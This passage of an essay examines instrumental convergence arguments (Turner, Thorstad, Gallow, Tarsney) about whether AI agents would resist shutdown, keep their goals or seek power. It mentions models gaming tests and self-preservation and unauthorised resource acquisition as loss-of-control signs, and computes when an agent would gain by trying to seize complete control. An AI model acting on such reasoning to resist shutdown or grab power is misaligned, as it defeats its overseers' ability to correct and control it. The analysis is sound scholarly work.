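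Whether a hungry agent also has a reason to survive depends on whether it wants only to end its hunger or also values the meals themselves. Suppose that hunger counts as −10 for the agent and the absence of hunger as 0. A future with some hunger is then worse than no future, and shutdown would end the hunger as surely as a meal would. If each good meal counts as +10, the agent loses those meals by being shut down. This is Pepper's distinction between aversions and appetitions, and it suggests that an agent with only aversions might not resist shutdown and might even seek it. Tolman's rule would block this conclusion. It requires an act released by the drive to remove what aroused the drive, so an agent that someone else shuts down hasn't satisfied its hunger.

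The two accounts also differ on whether an agent will keep its goals unchanged. An agent that wants bread on the table would refuse a change that made it content with photographs of bread, for the reason Omohundro gave. An agent that wants the satisfaction of whatever drives it has might welcome a drive that is easier to satisfy. A robot that wanted only reward wouldn't mind if its engineers started to reward it for fetching water instead of bread, as long as the reward was as high. It would still object to losing its interest in reward if that meant getting less reward.

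Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires any agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Once it gives up a goal, it no longer has that goal, so neglecting it is not irrational in this sense.

This shows that an agent can change its goals without being irrational later. It is less convincing about the moment of the decision. If the robot wants bread next week and can see that a proposed change would lead to less of it, it has a reason to refuse while it still has the old goal. Gallow accepts that rational agents have some bias towards keeping their desires, but gives an exception. He imagines an agent that wants only to press the button on its left as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press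 the button on its right, and pressing that one changes its desire back, so the agent can best achieve its goal by repeatedly changing it.

### What theorems about power assume

Bostrom argued informally, from examples, while later writers tried to prove that most goals lead to the pursuit of power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) model an environment as a finite set of states, such as positions in a house. The agent's actions move it between states, and a reward function gives each state a number. They ask what an agent that always acts optimally would do under most reward functions.

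Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best of the four, swapping shutdown's reward with another state's gives a function that makes that other state best. There are three other states, so three functions favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown. In a game such as Pac-Man, a living player can reach thousands of states that a dead one can't, so the ratio is far higher.

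Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can freely choose between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that if the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of all those after another, most reward functions favour the action with more options. This holds however much the agent discounts the future, but few environments have such symmetry. The second result, about shutdown, applies to more environments, but it concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that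 agents that are almost as patient would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that real systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good reward functions, not random ones.

The assumption about average reward excludes the milk errand, because a single delivery adds nothing to an average over an unlimited future, however much the agent wants to make it. The theorem is a much better fit for an agent that wants to keep a signal high or a loaf on the table at all times.

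Thorstad objects to counting states at all. Suppose we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could then keep agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike, we can no longer predict what it will do by counting states. We then also lose the argument that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many.

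The objection is strong, and it matters for the four goals above. A robot that cares only about its signal treats a thousand rooms with a high signal as equally good. It avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop the signal, even if there were only one room. A robot that wanted to deliver one loaf, and has delivered it, may be indifferent between a thousand rooms and shutdown. In both cases, we learn more about whether the robot would avoid shutdown from the content of its goal than from the number of rooms.

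Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it actually has. We can't predict what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown. That fact would be useful if designers produced values more or less at random, but no theorem about reward functions can establish that they do, because it depends on how they build and train agents.

### Choosing goals at random

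Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants. He supposes that its desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, so that no outcome is likely to satisfy it better than any other, and we can't infer how much it wants one outcome from how much it wants another. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is to gather resources.

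A bias appears when the agent has three or more options. If the strengths of its desires also follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, because chance averages out its likes and dislikes. An action with one certain outcome could be very good or very bad by the agent's standards. If an action could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, its value varies only half as much, so it is less often the best option and less often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities of choosing three actions are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This bias might lead an agent to avoid improving its own mind, since it can't predict what it would do afterwards.

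Gallow also finds some bias towards options that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, resources or better abilities as such. He concludes that the argument at best weakly supports the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

Gallow's assumptions suit an agent whose desires have no pattern. They imply that how much an agent likes one world is no evidence of how much it likes another. But an agent that wants as many loaves as possible likes a world with 1,001 loaves about as much as one with 1,000, and nearly all of its desires are related in this way. If training tends to produce simple goals such as reward or bread, drawing the value of each outcome separately will understate how useful resources are likely to be.

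Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the argument. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and assumes that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own goals. One position gives the agent more power than another if the agent can bring about everything it could from the other position, with the same probabilities, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more power. The agent is practically certain to choose that position if the extra power would let it improve on any result in every direction.

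Survival roughly fits this definition, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same results as if it were dead. Free information also fits, since the agent can ignore it. Resources such as money or energy fit less exactly. They might help with almost any goal, but an agent usually has to give up other options to get them.

Most real choices involve such trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict all of these choices. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has to choose between two kinds of power. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

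| What the agent is like | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney distinguishes agents that are "easy to please", which seek protection against the worst outcomes, from agents that are "hard to please", which seek to make the best outcomes more likely. So we have to know something about an agent's goals to predict which kind of power it will seek.

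A hungry agent that would accept any food is fairly easy to please, and an agent that always wants more loaves is hard to please. Suppose that each could try to take complete control of its surroundings. If it succeeds it gets everything it wants, and if it fails it gets nothing:

- An agent with a 95 per cent chance of getting its milk anyway should try only if it is more than 95 per cent likely to succeed.
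- An agent that expects 63 of its 100 periods of signal should try if it is more than 63 per cent likely to succeed.
- An agent that expects a tenth of the loaves it could have with complete control should try if it is more than 10 per cent likely to succeed.

These figures agree with Tarsney's conclusion that near-absolute power will tempt most such agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. Of the two agents, the one with a limited goal is usually in the better position. Tarsney thinks the argument may be of little use for predicting what any agent will do in a world where many are powerful and none has a good chance of complete control.

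He also notes that power in his sense need not come at anyone else's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. His theorems leave out agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. If such agents are included, no form of power is certain to attract an agent, although he suspects that random agents would still be more likely than not to seek power.

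### Limits and side effects in trained systems

Thorstad thinks language models already give us a reason to doubt that advanced systems would pursue a single aim whatever the consequences. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a future system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do the same if it were superintelligent and had this aim. It answered that it would not, and that it wanted to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

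The answer shows that the model can recognise the problem with Russell's plan, which a system that understood only the literal instruction could not do. It is weak evidence about what a model would do with real laboratories and a deadline, because the coding models that gamed their tests may also have been able to explain why they shouldn't.

*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises the same doubt about decisions that affect the natural world. Language models generally choose to protect life when a dilemma is obvious, but they might choose differently under a quota, a threat to decommission them or an instruction to treat one measure as the only objective. That last instruction makes a model with several concerns more like the agent that wants only digits of pi, so it removes the other concerns that Thorstad's objection relies on.

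Some simpler systems pursue a means too far for a reason unrelated to convergence. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It resembles the miser more than Bostrom's agent, because it kept acquiring a resource that no longer served its original purpose. Thorstad doubts that a language model would make this mistake, since any current model can explain why the keys are useless without the chests. But that ability may not prevent the mistake, since a miser can explain what money is for and still hoard it.

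*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of seven warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system, including self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission. A system could show both because they serve its final goal, because training rewarded them directly, or because it is imitating stories about machines that behave this way. People would have to stop it in all three cases, but only the first would support the convergence argument.

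An experimenter could test whether a model pursues something as a means or for another reason by changing the goal and keeping everything else the same, much as Adams and Dickinson changed what a food was worth to their rats. Suppose a model runs a simulated bakery and can buy more ovens than it needs. The experimenter varies whether it has to make exactly 100 loaves or as many as possible, and whether the bakery closes tonight or stays open for a year. If the model buys extra ovens only when it has no upper limit and plenty of time, it is treating them as a means. If it buys them just as often when it needs 100 loaves by tonight and already has enough ovens, the extra ovens don't help it reach its goal, and the explanation must be a habit, a misunderstanding or a liking for ovens.
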